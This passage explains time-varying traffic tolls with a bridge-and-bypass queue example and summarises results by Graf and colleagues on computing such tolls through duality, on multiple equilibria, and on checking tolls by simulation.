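The example now also has a bypass that takes ten minutes longer than the bridge, however many cars use it. Without tolls, the queue at the bridge grows until 7.50, when the wait reaches ten minutes. Drivers then begin to use the bypass, which keeps the wait at ten minutes until eight. Drivers lose 137.5 hours in total. To prevent any queue, a planner would send 200 cars an hour over the bypass from seven to eight, for a total loss of 33 hours.

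In results published in August 2026, Graf and colleagues show how to find tolls for a target of this kind. They use the same idea as the linear program that enforces a static target pattern. Their problem has a separate limit for each moment on the traffic entering each road, so it has infinitely many constraints, and its dual prices are tolls that vary with time. In the example, one more place on the bridge between seven and eight would save a driver ten minutes, so the toll is worth ten minutes. After eight, everyone fits on the bridge and the toll is zero.

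The method relies on the duality condition mentioned earlier. Graf and colleagues prove that, with a single destination, this condition holds whenever drivers' costs are travel times weighted by their value of time and the target traffic lasts for a limited period. Their model covers queues like the one at the bridge and roads whose travel time rises in proportion to the number of cars on them. If all drivers are alike and travel times are piecewise linear, a planner can compute the tolls in a finite number of steps.

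Even then, the target is only one of the equilibria. With a toll worth exactly ten minutes, drivers are indifferent between the empty bridge and the bypass, so everyone taking the bypass is also an equilibrium, with a loss of 200 hours over the peak hour. A toll worth nine minutes prevents this, but a one-minute queue forms at the bridge and the total loss is about 47 hours.

The theorems also leave the planner to choose the target and assume that every road can have a toll at every moment. The problem is harder still when drivers can choose when to leave. Graf and colleagues describe Frascaria and Olver's result that, for identical drivers with one origin and one destination, time-varying tolls can enforce the pattern with the lowest total cost of travelling and of arriving too early or late.

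According to a survey that Graf and colleagues quote, nearly all studies of dynamic pricing choose a pricing strategy and then simulate it. As a last check, a planner can likewise run tolls from a static model through a simulation with queues and, if possible, with drivers who can change their departure times. In work on queuing models that Graf and colleagues cite, Rosner, Schröder and Vargas Koch show that tolls that stay constant over time can lead to several equilibria with different costs, and that traffic may not reach a steady state in finite time. The planner should therefore repeat the simulation with different initial queues and compare the results.
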